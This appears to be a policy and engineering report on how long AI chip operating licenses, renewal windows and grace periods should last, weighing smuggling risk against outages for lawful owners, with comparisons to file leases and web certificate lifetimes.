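In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. According to CSIS, the regulator cited claims by American experts that the chips could reveal their location or be disabled remotely. Nvidia denied the claims. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that Reber's post appeared the following week in English and Chinese.

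An operating license would make part of this suspicion true, because a US issuer could stop chips in another country by refusing to renew their licenses. Nvidia now has little to lose in China, where its revenue from data center chips is near zero, according to a company statement that The Standard cites. Other countries may be a larger concern, since CSIS warns that governments in Asia, the Middle East and Europe could turn to suppliers they consider more neutral. It points to Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which have reconsidered buying American F-35 fighter jets, partly because they fear the US could control the jets through their software.

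Sharing control of the licenses could reassure some buyers. Petrie suggests in his 2024 design that a license might need signatures from two-thirds of the approved regulators. With three regulators, any two could renew a license, so the United States could not by itself stop a foreign data center. It also could not by itself stop a smuggled chip, so it might reject the arrangement.

A longer license gives a foreign buyer more time to respond to a political dispute. If the United States refused renewal, a data center on one-day licenses would stop within a day, while one on the 30-day license with a ten-day window and seven days of grace would have 17 to 37 days to negotiate. A one-year license might leave enough time to buy and install other chips, but only if the refusal came soon after a renewal. A longer license would not reassure a buyer who suspects that the chip also contains a secret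 off switch. That buyer would need independent experts to inspect the chip's design.

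## What a grace period adds and what it gives away

A grace period keeps lawful chips running when a renewal goes wrong. It keeps refused chips running for just as long, which suggests that it is only a longer license under another name. This argument rests on three assumptions:

1. The chip works normally during the grace period.
2. Nobody learns anything new when the grace period starts.
3. Every chip gets the grace period automatically when its license expires, and at no other time.

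If all three are true, the nominal expiry date has no effect. A 30-day license with a ten-day window and seven days of grace is equivalent to a 37-day license with a 17-day window and no grace. Under either one, the chip can renew from day 20 and stops on day 37. Its outage buffer is 17 days, and it runs for an average of 27 days after a refusal. You can convert any license by adding G to both T and L and setting G to zero. A smuggler who knows the rules can plan on using all 37 days.

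So the argument is correct for an unconditional, silent grace period. The nominal date might still prompt some owners to renew on time, but once they learn that nothing happens on day 30, they may start treating day 37 as the deadline.

### A day of grace compared with a day of renewal window

An extra day of renewal window (L) or grace period (G) adds a day to the outage buffer, but the extra day of grace gives a diverted chip more time. It postpones every hard stop by a day, so it adds a full day to both the average and the longest residual life. An extra day of renewal window only makes chips replace their licenses a day sooner, which adds half a day to the average residual life and leaves the longest unchanged.

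The table shows two ways to add seven days to the outage buffer of a 30-day license.

| License | Renews every | Outage buffer | Average residual life | Longest residual life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 10, G = 0 | 20 days | 10 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| L = 17, G = 0 | 13 days | 17 days | 23.5 days | 30 days |
| L = 10, G = 7 | 20 days | 17 days | 27 days | 37 days |

The wider window requires about ten more renewals per chip each year. That hardly matters if software renews the licenses over a network, but it matters if staff carry them into a disconnected site or if each license uses up a fuse. Over five years, a chip that renews every 20 days needs about 91 licenses, which 100 spare fuses could record. A chip that renews every 13 days needs about 140, which is more than those fuses could record.

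Unlike a wider renewal window, a grace period also helps an owner who first tries to renew on the day of expiry, when the window has already closed. It can also be longer than the license itself, which a window can't, so even a one-day license with enough grace can survive a weekend outage.

### Nvidia's lease settings

The NVIDIA License System, which supplies licenses for NVIDIA's Virtual GPU Software, relies on a wide renewal window. The user guide for version 3.6.1, the current version in July 2026, gives the example of a one-day lease with a renewal period of 20%. The client (the machine using the license) tries to renew after 20% of the lease, or every 4.8 hours. If it loses its connection, it has 19.2 hours left to restore it before the lease ends and the license becomes invalid.

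In this report's terms, T is 24 hours, L is 19.2 hours and G is zero. If an AI accelerator used these settings, it would run for 19.2 to 24 hours after a refusal, or 21.6 on average. Raising the renewal period to 80% of T would reduce the average to 14.4 hours but cut the outage buffer to 4.8 hours.

Customers can change the length of the lease. Luk (2021) describes a client setting that accepts anything from ten minutes to seven days, with a default of one day. In version 3.6.1, an administrator can also set a minimum and maximum that override the client's request. GE allows longer leases on its local license server, from 7 to 54 days with a default of 21 (*Modifying Lease Expiry Period*).

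NVIDIA's documentation is less clear about what happens when a machine's lease expires while it is working. An FAQ updated in April 2026 refers customers whose machines lose contact with the license server to the rules for unlicensed machines. Under NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* for release 16, the 24 hours before CUDA stops run from when the machine starts, not from when its lease expires. Read literally, these rules would give a machine that had already been running for a week no grace period, and CUDA would stop as soon as its lease expired.

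Even with a one-day lease, Nvidia cannot necessarily cut off a customer within a day, because customers can run a license server on their own premises, disconnected from Nvidia, using a license file that is valid for three years from download. If operating licenses worked this way, a smuggler who took the server along with the chips could presumably keep renewing the licenses until the file expired. The license duration T limits residual life only if the issuer signs each license itself, or if a local server's authority to sign also expires quickly.

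### Grace that raises an alarm

If the issuer investigates every chip that enters its grace period, the nominal expiry date does have an effect. The chip doesn't have to store or send anything extra, because the issuer can see from its own records which device IDs have failed to renew.

Suppose a site has 10,000 chips and 200 of them are now in another country, where their holder cannot obtain renewals. At nominal expiry, the issuer sees that 200 chips from the site have missed their renewals and sends an inspector. The missing chips still get their full grace period, but the inspector may find evidence about other chips whose holders are still renewing licenses under false pretenses. Some missed renewals will be false alarms, because owners also retire chips and switch them off for repairs.

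Nvidia's system similarly gives temporary licenses to customers who run out. If a customer has 100 licenses and all are in use, up to ten more machines can get one for a limited time, and the system may warn the administrators. An issuer could also limit how many chips at one site may be in grace at once, but it would have to enforce the limit through signed messages because a chip can't reliably count the other chips around it.

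The benefit comes from the alarm rather than the grace period, because a 37-day license would work just as well if the issuer investigated every chip that had not renewed by day 30.

### Grace after a restart

A grace period that begins at start-up, instead of at expiry, would help a chip that loses its allowance in a power cut while the issuer is unreachable.

The chip must not get a new grace period every time it starts up. Nvidia's release 16 rules allow full performance for 20 minutes after a machine starts. If restarting resets the count, a user could keep full performance by restarting every 20 minutes. If an AI accelerator had a 24-hour grace period that reset the same way, the holder could restart it once a day and never need another license.

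To prevent this, the chip could allow only one grace period before its next full renewal, but it would need a permanent record that it had used it. Petrie's main 2025 design keeps no such record. One of his variants counts licenses by blowing fuses, and a chip could blow an extra fuse for each grace period. He warns that writing to these fuses depends on an external high-voltage source, which an attacker might be able to disable. The chip should therefore blow the fuse and confirm that it has blown before starting the grace period.

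Smugglers benefit more from a grace period after a restart than from any other kind. A chip that loses its allowance in shipping would otherwise not work on arrival. If the grace period were three days, a shipment of 10,000 chips would provide 30,000 chip-days, and the holder could choose when to use them.

### Time to save work and shut down

An issuer could instead let an expired chip save its results but do no new work. Petrie does not propose this, but in his 2025 design, the circuits that control arithmetic could stop at expiry while those that control data movement kept running for another hour. The chip would need separate allowances for the two kinds of circuit.

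A one-hour grace period would be more than enough to copy out a chip's memory. At an illustrative one gigabyte per second, copying 80 gigabytes would take 80 seconds. The holder of a diverted chip would gain only a copy of its latest results, which they could have saved before expiry.

Slowing the chip during the grace period is a cruder way to limit what it can do. Seven days at 1% of normal speed amounts to about 1.7 hours of full-speed work. But one slow chip can hold up thousands of others in a training job, so this kind of grace period would do little for the lawful owners who need it most.

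### Signed emergency extensions

An emergency extension is a short license that the issuer, or a backup signer, grants to a chip that cannot renew normally. A grace period built into the chip, by contrast, goes to every chip automatically. Before accepting an extension, the chip has to verify the signature, confirm that the extension is for its own device ID, and check that it has not already used the extension. Petrie's random numbers already provide this last check.

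If the issuer's servers are down, someone else has to sign. In Petrie's main design, the public keys that verify licenses are wired permanently into the circuits, so the backup signer's key would have to exist before the factory made the chips. It would also be one more key to steal. A designer could limit the damage by having the chip accept only a few days of extensions from the backup signer between full renewals, but the chip would then need another permanent record.

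For chips with calendar licenses, the backup signer could extend every license with a single signed notice. The notice could list refused chips that must ignore it. At 16 bytes per device ID, a list of 500 chips would be 8 kilobytes. This method does not work with Petrie's 2025 circuits, because each needs a reply to its own random number.

A few signed extensions kept at each data center for emergencies would be stored licenses, and a thief who took them along with the chips could use them all.

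| Form of grace | What the chip must store or verify | What a diverted chip gains after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | When its license expires | The whole grace period at full speed |
| With an alarm | Nothing more | The whole grace period, but the issuer investigates |
| Once, after a restart | A permanent record that it has used its grace | The grace period once, even if shipping wiped its license |
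| Saving work only | Separate allowances for arithmetic and data movement | A copy of its latest results |
| Signed extension | The signature, the device ID, and that the extension is new | Nothing, unless the holder deceives the signer |

### How much time each purpose needs

A grace period can allow time to repair a failed renewal, appeal a mistaken refusal or end a job safely. These need very different amounts of time, so a single grace period long enough for all three would be too long for most of them.

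Many failed renewals have simple causes. NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting* reference tells customers to check the event log, the client's configuration, the network connection, and the date and time. An engineer could probably do this within a few hours, so most of the delay comes from waiting for someone to notice the failure. Over a three-day weekend, the delay could last four days, from Friday evening to Tuesday evening.

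The issuer can provide those four days through the renewal window, because when a chip applies early, the problem also shows up early. A weekly license with a four-day window and no grace period has an average residual life of 5.5 days. A one-day window with three days of grace provides the same outage buffer but raises the average to seven days.

Some repairs take much longer than that. NVIDIA aims to release a fix for a reported security flaw in its on-premises license server within 90 days, or as soon as possible if attackers could already be exploiting it. An issuer that took its servers offline for that long would need a 90-day buffer, which would defeat the purpose of a weekly license. Backup servers or signed extensions are better for handling long failures. NVIDIA's system lets customers link up to nine license servers, so that another takes over if one fails.

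Ending a job safely takes minutes, and an operator needs a grace period for this only if they ignored the approaching expiry. An appeal may take days or weeks, but only owners who were refused a license need that time.

### A ten-day appeal

Suppose an owner has 10,000 chips on weekly licenses with a two-day renewal window and one day of grace. The issuer signs the licenses on 1 March. On 6 March, the owner applies to renew them, and the issuer refuses because an inspector recorded the wrong device IDs. The owner appeals the same day and wins on 16 March. The chips stopped on 9 March, so the owner has lost seven days of computing, or 70,000 chip-days, worth about $3.4 million at the illustrative rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

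An unconditional grace period would have to last 8 days to prevent this loss. It would raise the average residual life of diverted chips from 5.5 days to 12.5, and the longest from 8 days to 15.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many refusals are mistakes. Let e be the share of refused chips that are lawful, and suppose that stopping a lawful chip for a day does w times as much harm as letting a diverted chip run for a day. While appeals are pending, an extra day of grace does more good than harm if

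e × w > 1 − e

If stopping a lawful chip for a day does as much harm as letting an unlawful one run for a day, an extra day of grace is justified only when more than half of the refused chips are lawful. If stopping a lawful chip is nine times worse, the lawful share only has to exceed a tenth. Nobody can yet estimate that share, because no regulator is known to have refused an operating license.

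With signed extensions, the issuer does not have to make this trade for every chip. It could keep the one-day grace period and sign a seven-day extension for the 10,000 chips when the owner appeals. A smuggler's front company could appeal too, so the issuer should first ask for evidence, such as a random sample of the chips signing a number in front of an inspector.

The issuer can also give owners more time by telling them about a refusal as soon as it decides. If it had made its mistake on 2 March and told the owner that day, the owner would have had seven days before the hard stop instead of three. Early notice would also warn a smuggler, so investigators might object.

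Ten days may be enough to correct a clerical error, but not to settle an accusation like the one against Megaspeed, which was blacklisted at least 23 months after it first came under suspicion. In such a case, the issuer would have to keep signing extensions throughout the investigation or let the chips stop working before anyone had proved the accusation.

### Denying grace to a stolen chip

When an owner reports a chip stolen, no lawful user of that chip needs protecting, so the issuer has no reason to give it a grace period. But if the grace period is built into the chip, the issuer can't easily withhold it, because the chip can't distinguish a refusal to renew the license from an outage.

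The issuer could send a stolen chip a signed order to skip its grace period, but the thief would block it, as he would an off command. The grace period should therefore depend on a message that the holder wants the chip to receive. If a chip stops at expiry unless it gets a signed extension, the thief has to ask for one, and the issuer can refuse. If the issuer instead sends all chips the same signed extension with a list of stolen chips, the thief must load the list to get the extension, and he cannot delete his chip from the list without invalidating the signature.

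An issuer could also write the length of the grace period into each license. If it has doubts about a customer but too little evidence to refuse renewal, it could renew with a shorter license and no grace period. This takes effect only at the next renewal, so it doesn't help with a chip stolen the day after it received a license with seven days of grace.

Any backup signer also needs an up-to-date list of stolen chips. Otherwise, a thief could attack the issuer's servers, or wait for them to fail, and then ask the backup signer for an extension.

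## How file leases and web certificates set their durations

Computer scientists weighed short permissions against long ones decades before anyone proposed licensing chips. In 1989, two Stanford researchers worked out how long a computer should rely on its own copy of a shared file before checking with the server. More recently, browser makers and the organizations that certify websites agreed to cut the life of a web certificate in steps, from 398 days to 47.

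### Ten-second leases on files

A computer that keeps a local copy of a server's file can open it quickly, but the copy goes out of date if someone changes the original. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed that the server issue a lease with each copy. Until the lease expires, nobody can change the file without the leaseholder's approval, so the holder can use its copy without checking with the server. After that, the holder must renew the lease before using the copy again.

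A longer lease means fewer renewals. But if the holder crashes or loses its connection, it can't approve changes, and anyone who wants to change the file has to wait for the lease to expire. A server that restarts after a crash also has to wait, normally for the longest term it had granted.

Suppose a computer reads a file R times a second on average, at random moments, and renews only when it needs the file. Each renewal covers the read that prompted it and about R × t more during a lease of t seconds. Since a renewal takes two messages,

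renewal messages per second = 2R ÷ (1 + R × t)

Gray and Cheriton measured 0.864 reads a second on V, a research operating system, while a workstation recompiled software. When every read required a check, the checks made up 30% of the server's traffic. The ten-second row below gives their results for files that only one computer uses, and the other rows are calculated from the formula.

| Lease term | Renewal traffic, relative to checking every read | Total traffic above that of a lease that never expires | Longest wait for an unreachable holder |
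|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 54% | 23% | 1 second |
| 10 seconds | 10% | 4.5% | 10 seconds |
| 30 seconds | 3.7% | 1.6% | 30 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 0.2% | 0.1% | 10 minutes |

Gray and Cheriton favored ten-second leases. A ten-minute lease would reduce the server's total traffic by only about another 4%, but anyone else who wanted to change a file might wait 60 times as long. In a simulation based on the recorded reads, short leases did even better than the formula predicted, because real reads come in bursts. The recording was short and covered one computer, so they had to estimate the effects of sharing.

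Chip renewals show the same diminishing returns. Replacing one-day licenses with 30-day ones eliminates about 353 of a chip's 365 renewals a year, and moving to one-year licenses eliminates only 11 more. A chip that is refused renewal also keeps running until its current license expires, just as a file server has to wait for an unreachable client's lease to expire.

But the model leaves out the harm from issuer outages, which matters most to lawful chip owners. Gray and Cheriton assumed failures were too rare to affect average response times, and they considered short leases an advantage when failures did occur. With chips, a shorter license makes an issuer outage more harmful, so Gray and Cheriton's ten-second answer is of little use in deciding how long an operating license should last.

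They also subtract delivery time and an allowance for clock error from each lease. Delivery took milliseconds on their network, but if staff need two days to carry a seven-day calendar license to a disconnected data center, the chip gets only five days of use. A one-day license would expire on the way.

### Leases that adapt to use

According to the formula, a lease that covers nine further reads cuts renewals by 90%. Such a lease lasts about ten seconds at V's read rate, but nine minutes for a file that a computer reads once a minute. Gray and Cheriton suggested that a server could monitor use and set a different term for each file and computer. A file that many computers keep changing might get no lease, while a distant computer might get a longer one to make up for slow delivery.

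System software was a special case because it accounted for almost half of all reads in the recording and none of it changed. The server could cover a whole directory with one lease and regularly broadcast an extension to every computer. To change a file, the server would leave it out of the next extension and wait for the current lease to expire. Similarly, a chip's license expires if the issuer refuses to renew it.

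In *Using Leases to Support Server-Driven Consistency in Large-Scale Systems*, Yin, Alvisi and colleagues applied grouping to the web. Under their "volume leases", a computer needs both a long lease on each file and a short lease on that file's group, so one short renewal covers many files. In simulations of web traffic, grouping cut messages at the servers by up to 40% compared with a standard method. An issuer could combine a long license for each chip with a short one for the whole site, but the site license would need a list of refused chips.

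An issuer could also give longer licenses to customers with good inspection records. But a smuggler, unlike a file, can deliberately behave well until it receives a long license.

### Why browsers rely on expiry

A web certificate is a file that links a site's name to a cryptographic key. An organization called a certificate authority signs it after checking that the applicant controls the name, and browsers reject it once it expires. Until then, anyone who steals the site's private key may be able to impersonate the site, unless the authority revokes the certificate (declares it invalid early).

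Revocation works only if browsers find out about it. They can download lists of revoked certificates or ask about each one, but lists may be out of date, and queries slow down pages and sometimes get no answer. Certificate authorities and browser makers set common standards through the CA/Browser Forum. Its *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), a rule change that shortens certificate lifetimes, cites these problems among its reasons and calls validity periods and their enforcement "incredibly reliable" by comparison.

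Often, nobody revokes the certificate. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) examined 675,000 certificates that had outlived their domain names and found that only 4.3% had been revoked. Revocation cut the remaining life of the revoked certificates by a median of 82 days, while most of the others lasted close to their 90-day maximum. *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) found that after a site had moved elsewhere, its old hosting company could still present its certificate until the certificate expired 11 to 18 days later.

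Revocation can be fast when software makers push it to devices. In October 2026, an attacker proved they held the private keys for eight certificates that the authority eMudhra used to sign other certificates. Mozilla learned of this on 17 October, and Firefox and Chrome blocked the eight certificates the same day, according to Root.cz's *Certifikační autoritě eMudhra unikly klíče, prohlížeče urychleně revokují*. Apple devices followed two days later and Microsoft products a day after that. Unlike these browser users, who had no reason to avoid the block, a smuggler would try to keep an off command from reaching a chip.

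### From 398 days to 47

The CA/Browser Forum's earliest rules allowed certificates to last 60 months. A 2019 ballot described roughly annual renewal as "a starting point for further improvements" (CA/Browser Forum, 2019). The 2025 ballot set the current schedule, and UW–Madison's *SSL/TLS Certificate* confirms its validity limits and dates.

| Certificates issued | Maximum validity | Maximum age of the check on who controls the name |
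|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days |

The last column shows how long an authority can keep issuing certificates based on an old check of who controls a name. Under the 398-day limits, someone who lost control of a name just after a check could get a new certificate on the last day the check counted, and so hold a valid certificate for up to 796 days after losing the name. Under the 2029 limits, the maximum is 57 days. The maximum would have been 445 days if the forum had shortened only the certificates and kept the 398-day limit on checks.

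Apple proposed the ballot, and voting closed on 11 April 2025. Twenty-five certificate authorities voted for it, five abstained and none opposed it. All four participating browser makers (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) voted in favor. Site owners, who must handle the extra renewals, have no voting category of their own. The rules took effect on 16 May 2025 (Zacharopoulos, 2025, *Results of Review Period*).

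One of the abstainers, the Taiwanese authority TWCA, called the step from 100 days to 47 "too drastic". It feared that sites without automatic renewal would give up encrypted connections, according to AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*. Chip buyers might similarly switch to suppliers that require no license. The forum acknowledged that it could not foresee every effect of its schedule, which was one reason it spread the changes over several years and left room to revise them.

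### Six-day certificates

Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit authority that issues free certificates, is shortening certificate lifetimes faster than the rules require. It began in 2015 with 90-day certificates, which were short-lived enough to encourage automatic renewal but lasted long enough for people to renew by hand, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*. The default will fall to 64 days on 10 February 2027 and 45 days on 16 February 2028, according to *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* from ISRG, which runs Let's Encrypt.

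Let's Encrypt already offers certificates that last 160 hours (just over six days). *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026) says Let's Encrypt has no plan to make these the default. Let's Encrypt's *Profiles* recommends them only to people who fully trust their automation and warns that the option "is not for everyone".

Let's Encrypt's *Integration Guide* advises owners to renew a certificate when a third of its life remains, or half for certificates that last less than ten days. Browsers don't provide a grace period after expiry, so the time left at renewal is the longest outage an owner can withstand. The table shows what the same settings would mean for a chip.

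| Validity period (T) | Time left at renewal (L) | Renewals a year | Average residual life after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 30 days | 6 | 60 days |
| 64 days | 21 days | 9 | 43 days |
| 45 days | 15 days | 12 | 30 days |
| 160 hours | 80 hours | 110 | 5 days |

On 8 May 2026, Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates for about two and a half hours because of a problem with one of its signing certificates, according to AppViewX's *Let’s Encrypt’s May 13 Changes*. Even the 80-hour buffer was more than 30 times as long as this outage. For longer outages, an adviser on the Let's Encrypt forum recommends having another certificate authority on standby (*Using shortlived in Prod*).

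If a renewal fails, the guide suggests retrying after one minute, then 10, then 100, and then once a day, and sending every error to an administrator. It also recommends that large sites renew in small batches, so that an outage affects only a few certificates.

Renewal rules based on a fixed number of days can fail when the validity period changes. Software that renews every 60 days works with a 90-day certificate but lets a 45-day one expire. Software that renews 30 days before expiry would replace a 45-day certificate after 15 days, and Encryption Consulting warns that the software might treat the early renewal as an error and skip it. Let's Encrypt can avoid both problems by telling the software when to renew. According to Let's Encrypt (2026), this also helped the online shopping company Shopify, whose fixed rule could cause bursts of renewals.

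### Renewal failures since March 2026

The first 200-day certificates, issued on 15 March 2026, expired on 1 October. In TechRadar's *Why October 1, 2026, could be the day*, an executive at Sectigo, a certificate authority, had predicted a wave of outages that week. As of early December, no one appears to have published a measurement of whether renewal failures increased.

Even the figures from before the change are weak evidence. In a 2025 CyberArk survey, 72% of organizations reported at least one certificate-related outage in the previous year, according to TechTarget's *TLS certificate lifetime changes*. CyberArk sells certificate management software, and the survey figure does not show how many renewals failed.

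A large disruption in October had a different cause, an error in GoDaddy's documentation. GoDaddy revoked 403,643 certificates, and browsers began warning people about government sites, according to Antipov (2026), in *403 643 сертификата — в мусор*. One affected company told its customers that the problem was purely a compliance issue and that nobody had compromised its certificate (Pingoru's *SSL Certificate for etailsolutions.com Revoked* (2026)). The forum's rules already require authorities to revoke some certificates within 24 hours, so owners should be able to replace one within a day. According to the 2025 ballot, many have not prepared for this.

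### How far the comparison with chips holds

A visitor's browser enforces a certificate's expiry date using a clock that the site's owner does not control. An accelerator's clock or meter, however, is held by someone who may want to defeat it. File leases have a similar weakness, since a computer with a slow clock keeps using a lease after the server considers it expired.

A certificate authority can also test within seconds whether an applicant controls a domain name, so a thief who has copied a site's key but does not control its name fails the next check. There is no equally quick and conclusive test of who holds a chip, so more frequent renewals may not expose a diverted chip any sooner.

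A website owner can usually replace an expired certificate in minutes. An online chip could receive a new license just as quickly, but a training job would already have stopped. For devices with intermittent connections, *Atlas* (2026) describes a gateway that forwards renewal requests while each private key stays on its device. A data center could collect its chips' requests the same way, unless it is fully disconnected.

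Most website owners want to comply, and an owner refused by one certificate authority can try another. Foreign authorities revoked 10,974 certificates belonging to about 1,300 Russian companies between July and November 2026, according to *Российские сайты под угрозой* (2026). Possible grounds included European and American sanctions and complaints from third parties. Browsers accept certificates from many authorities, but a chip with only one issuer's public key built in can't accept licenses from another. This makes it harder for a smuggler to get around a refusal, but it also makes a mistaken refusal more damaging to a lawful owner.

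### What a chip issuer could copy

Let's Encrypt waited for automatic renewal to become common before shortening its default certificate lifetime, and offered shorter certificates to volunteers first. Some systems still aren't ready for them. *Assessing SSL/TLS Certificate Centralization* (2025) found that about 36% of sampled certificates from the BRICS countries and 37% from the European Union were long-lived, and suggested that older systems without automatic renewal were part of the reason. An issuer of chip licenses could also start with volunteers to test whether its renewal system works. A voluntary trial wouldn't do much against smuggling, because a smuggler would choose the longest license available.

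The advice to renew early also applies to chips. A renewal window set as a fraction of the license's duration adjusts automatically when that duration changes. The 30-day operating license with a ten-day window already follows the one-third rule. Under the halfway rule, a weekly license would have a window of three and a half days.

An issuer could also announce shorter licenses well in advance. Let's Encrypt opened its 64-day certificates for testing on 14 October 2026, almost four months before they become the default, according to Help Net Security's *Let’s Encrypt TLS certificate lifetimes to drop from 90 to 64 days* (2026). Existing certificates will remain valid until they expire. An operating license states its own allowance, so an issuer could likewise reduce the allowance at each chip's next renewal.

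However, the chip's hardware may limit how far the issuer can shorten licenses. Shortening web certificates from 60 months to 47 days will require about 39 times as many renewals, which a server can handle with new software. Software can't add fuses to a chip that uses them to record its licenses, so the chip's designers have to decide before manufacture how short its licenses might one day need to be.

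## License durations from one day to one year compared

Published designs for AI chips mention license durations from half a day to three months. Most of these figures are examples or assumptions in a calculation.

### Published figures and their reasons

| Design | Duration | Purpose of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware licensing, 2024 | About six days of running | Example, with no reason given |
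| Embedded off-switches, 2025 | Half a day | Assumption in a security calculation |
| Embedded off-switches, circuits that count licenses | One day | Basis for estimating memory |
| Embedded off-switches, circuits without cryptography | About a month | Saves memory |
| Embedded off-switches, broken connections | "Days" | Gives people time to restore contact |
| Flexible guarantees, 2024 | Three months, adjustable | Example |
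| Flexible guarantees, 2025 | Three months, or one month at first | Example; the shorter limit speeds up early repairs |

In the 2024 firmware design, Petrie wants chips to need new licenses often enough that a stolen chip does not work for long, but he does not say how often. His 2025 paper assumes renewal every half day to test whether a random number could ever repeat, which would let an owner reuse an old license. At that rate, a million chips with 1,000 security circuits each would use about 3.7 trillion licenses in five years, and the chance that a new number matches an earlier one would still be only about 10<sup>−26</sup>. More frequent renewal makes this a harder test, so the half-day figure is not a guide to how often a chip should renew. The only duration the paper bases on an owner's needs is "days", to allow for broken connections.

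The last two rows come from reports on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a plan to seal each accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a separate processor that enforces agreed rules. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the processor could block the chip unless new firmware is installed regularly, for example every three months. It also describes a license that states the oldest firmware version a chip may run. An operator with a three-month license can ignore a new rule for three months, which the paper gives as a reason to make licenses shorter. It adds that very frequent renewal would burden operators, but it does not calculate which duration best balances the two concerns.

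Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, use the same three-month example. They suggest about one month for the first firmware versions, so that operators replace faulty ones quickly. Both reports focus mainly on keeping rules up to date, so their figures are little help in deciding how soon a stolen chip should stop working. Aarne and Petrie separately discuss an operating license signed by a national government but give no duration for it.

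Other proposals do not specify a license duration. CNAS (2024) calls only for a "periodically renewed" key. In the licensing section of *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, chips would check in from time to time, and the issuer could approve them automatically under normal conditions. Petrie describes the CNAS report and a RAND working paper from the same month as broad overviews that did not detail a particular licensing design. Burga's draft export rule in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* gives "monthly" as an example interval for location checks, not licenses.

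Ansari writes that hardware mechanisms for governing AI "remain largely unexamined from an engineering perspective", which may explain why reasoned figures are so scarce.

### Five durations compared

The table compares five licenses, each with a renewal window (L) equal to a third of its validity period (T) and no grace period. It assumes chips renew as soon as the window opens. The last column applies to a chip that someone diverts when it is new. The issuer renews it automatically for 200 days before refusing, and the chip would otherwise have worked for five years. The 200 days and the five years are both illustrative.

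| Validity period (T) | Average residual life | Renewals a year | Outage buffer | Share of a five-year life that the diverted chip runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.7 days | 548 | 8 hours | 11% |
| 7 days | 4.7 days | 78 | 2.3 days | 11% |
| 30 days | 20 days | 18 | 10 days | 12% |
| 90 days | 60 days | 6 | 30 days | 14% |
| 365 days | 243 days | 1.5 | 122 days | 24% |

If the window is always a third of T, the average residual life in days multiplied by the number of renewals a year is always 365. Halving the average time a refused chip keeps running therefore doubles the number of renewals.

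A one-day license stops a refused chip after 16 hours on average, but gives lawful owners very little protection from outages. A 12-hour outage would stop a quarter of a fleet with staggered renewal dates, and a 24-hour outage would stop all of it. A failure that begins at 10 p.m. could stop the first chips at 6 a.m., before most engineers arrive at work. Daily licenses could also exhaust a chip's memory too soon. A chip that replaces each license after 16 hours would use up Petrie's 2,000 fuses in less than four years, although they are meant to last five.

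A weekly license needs 78 renewals a year, which software can handle easily. Its 56-hour buffer is slightly too short for a normal weekend. If the issuer's servers fail at 6 p.m. on Friday, the first chips stop at 2 a.m. on Monday. Widening the window to half the license, or three and a half days, would keep every chip running until 6 a.m. on Tuesday. Each chip would renew about 104 times a year, and the average residual life would rise from 4.7 days to 5.25, which is a small loss of control.

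With a 30-day license, staff could carry new licenses into a disconnected site every 20 days, and an owner refused by mistake would have at least ten days to appeal. However, refused chips would keep running for 10 to 30 days. If the issuer refused to renew licenses for a stolen cluster of 10,000 chips, the holder would still get about 200,000 chip-days of use, worth $9.6 million at the illustrative rent of $48 per chip per day.

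A 90-day license requires only about six renewals a year and survives a month-long outage. People could handle so few renewals by hand, but they could forget how between one and the next. Chips refused a renewal would run for another 60 days on average, which could be enough to finish a substantial project.

Under a one-year license, a refused chip keeps working for eight months on average. The license still has some value, because the diverted chip in the table runs for 24% of its five-year life instead of all of it. A 90-day license reduces that share by ten percentage points, and a daily license reduces it by only three more. With a 200-day detection lag, most of the benefit of licensing comes from being able to refuse renewal at all. These percentages treat every day of use as equally valuable. A chip is probably worth most when it is new, so they may understate the harm done before refusal.

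### The duration with the lowest cost

The choice can also be treated as a calculation of costs. Let a be the cost of one renewal, in dollars. Let λ be the yearly chance that someone diverts a given chip and the issuer then refuses it, and let h be the harm, in dollars, for each day that a refused chip keeps running. With automatic renewal and no window or grace period, a refused chip runs for another T/2 days on average, so

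yearly cost per chip = 365a ÷ T + λhT ÷ 2

The first term is the cost of renewals, which falls as licenses get longer. The second is the expected harm from refused chips, which rises. Their sum is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

T* = √(730a ÷ (λh))

The table uses an illustrative λ of 2% and an illustrative h of $48, the daily rental value of a chip.

| Validity period (T) | Yearly cost per chip, a = $0.05 | Yearly cost per chip, a = $1 | Yearly cost per chip, a = $10 |
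|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $19 | $365 | $3,650 |
| 7 days | $6 | $56 | $525 |
| 30 days | $15 | $27 | $136 |
| 90 days | $43 | $47 | $84 |
| 365 days | $175 | $176 | $185 |
| **Cheapest duration (T\*)** | **6 days** | **28 days** | **87 days** |

Nobody has measured these inputs for AI chips. The value of h is especially doubtful because it is based on rent, which measures what a chip is worth to its user, not the harm a government wants to prevent. If a day of unauthorized use does ten times as much harm as assumed, the calculated duration falls from 28 days to 9.

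However, the square root makes the answer less sensitive to errors. If the true value of λ is four times the estimate, the best duration is half the calculated one. A license twice or half the best length raises the total cost by only 25%. An issuer with rough estimates could therefore use the formula to choose between a week, a month and a quarter, but not between 25 and 30 days.

The cost of one renewal per chip depends partly on how many chips share it. If a technician's visit to a disconnected site costs $500, the cost per chip is $0.05 at a site with 10,000 chips, $1 at a site with 500, and $10 at a site with 50. These are the three values in the table, so the best duration would be about a week for the largest site and three months for the smallest.

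Petrie and colleagues suggest making license renewal easier at disconnected sites with a data diode, a device that lets data flow in only one direction. Licenses could then come in without any risk of secrets leaving by the same path. This would not work with Petrie's 2025 circuits, because their random numbers have to leave the site.

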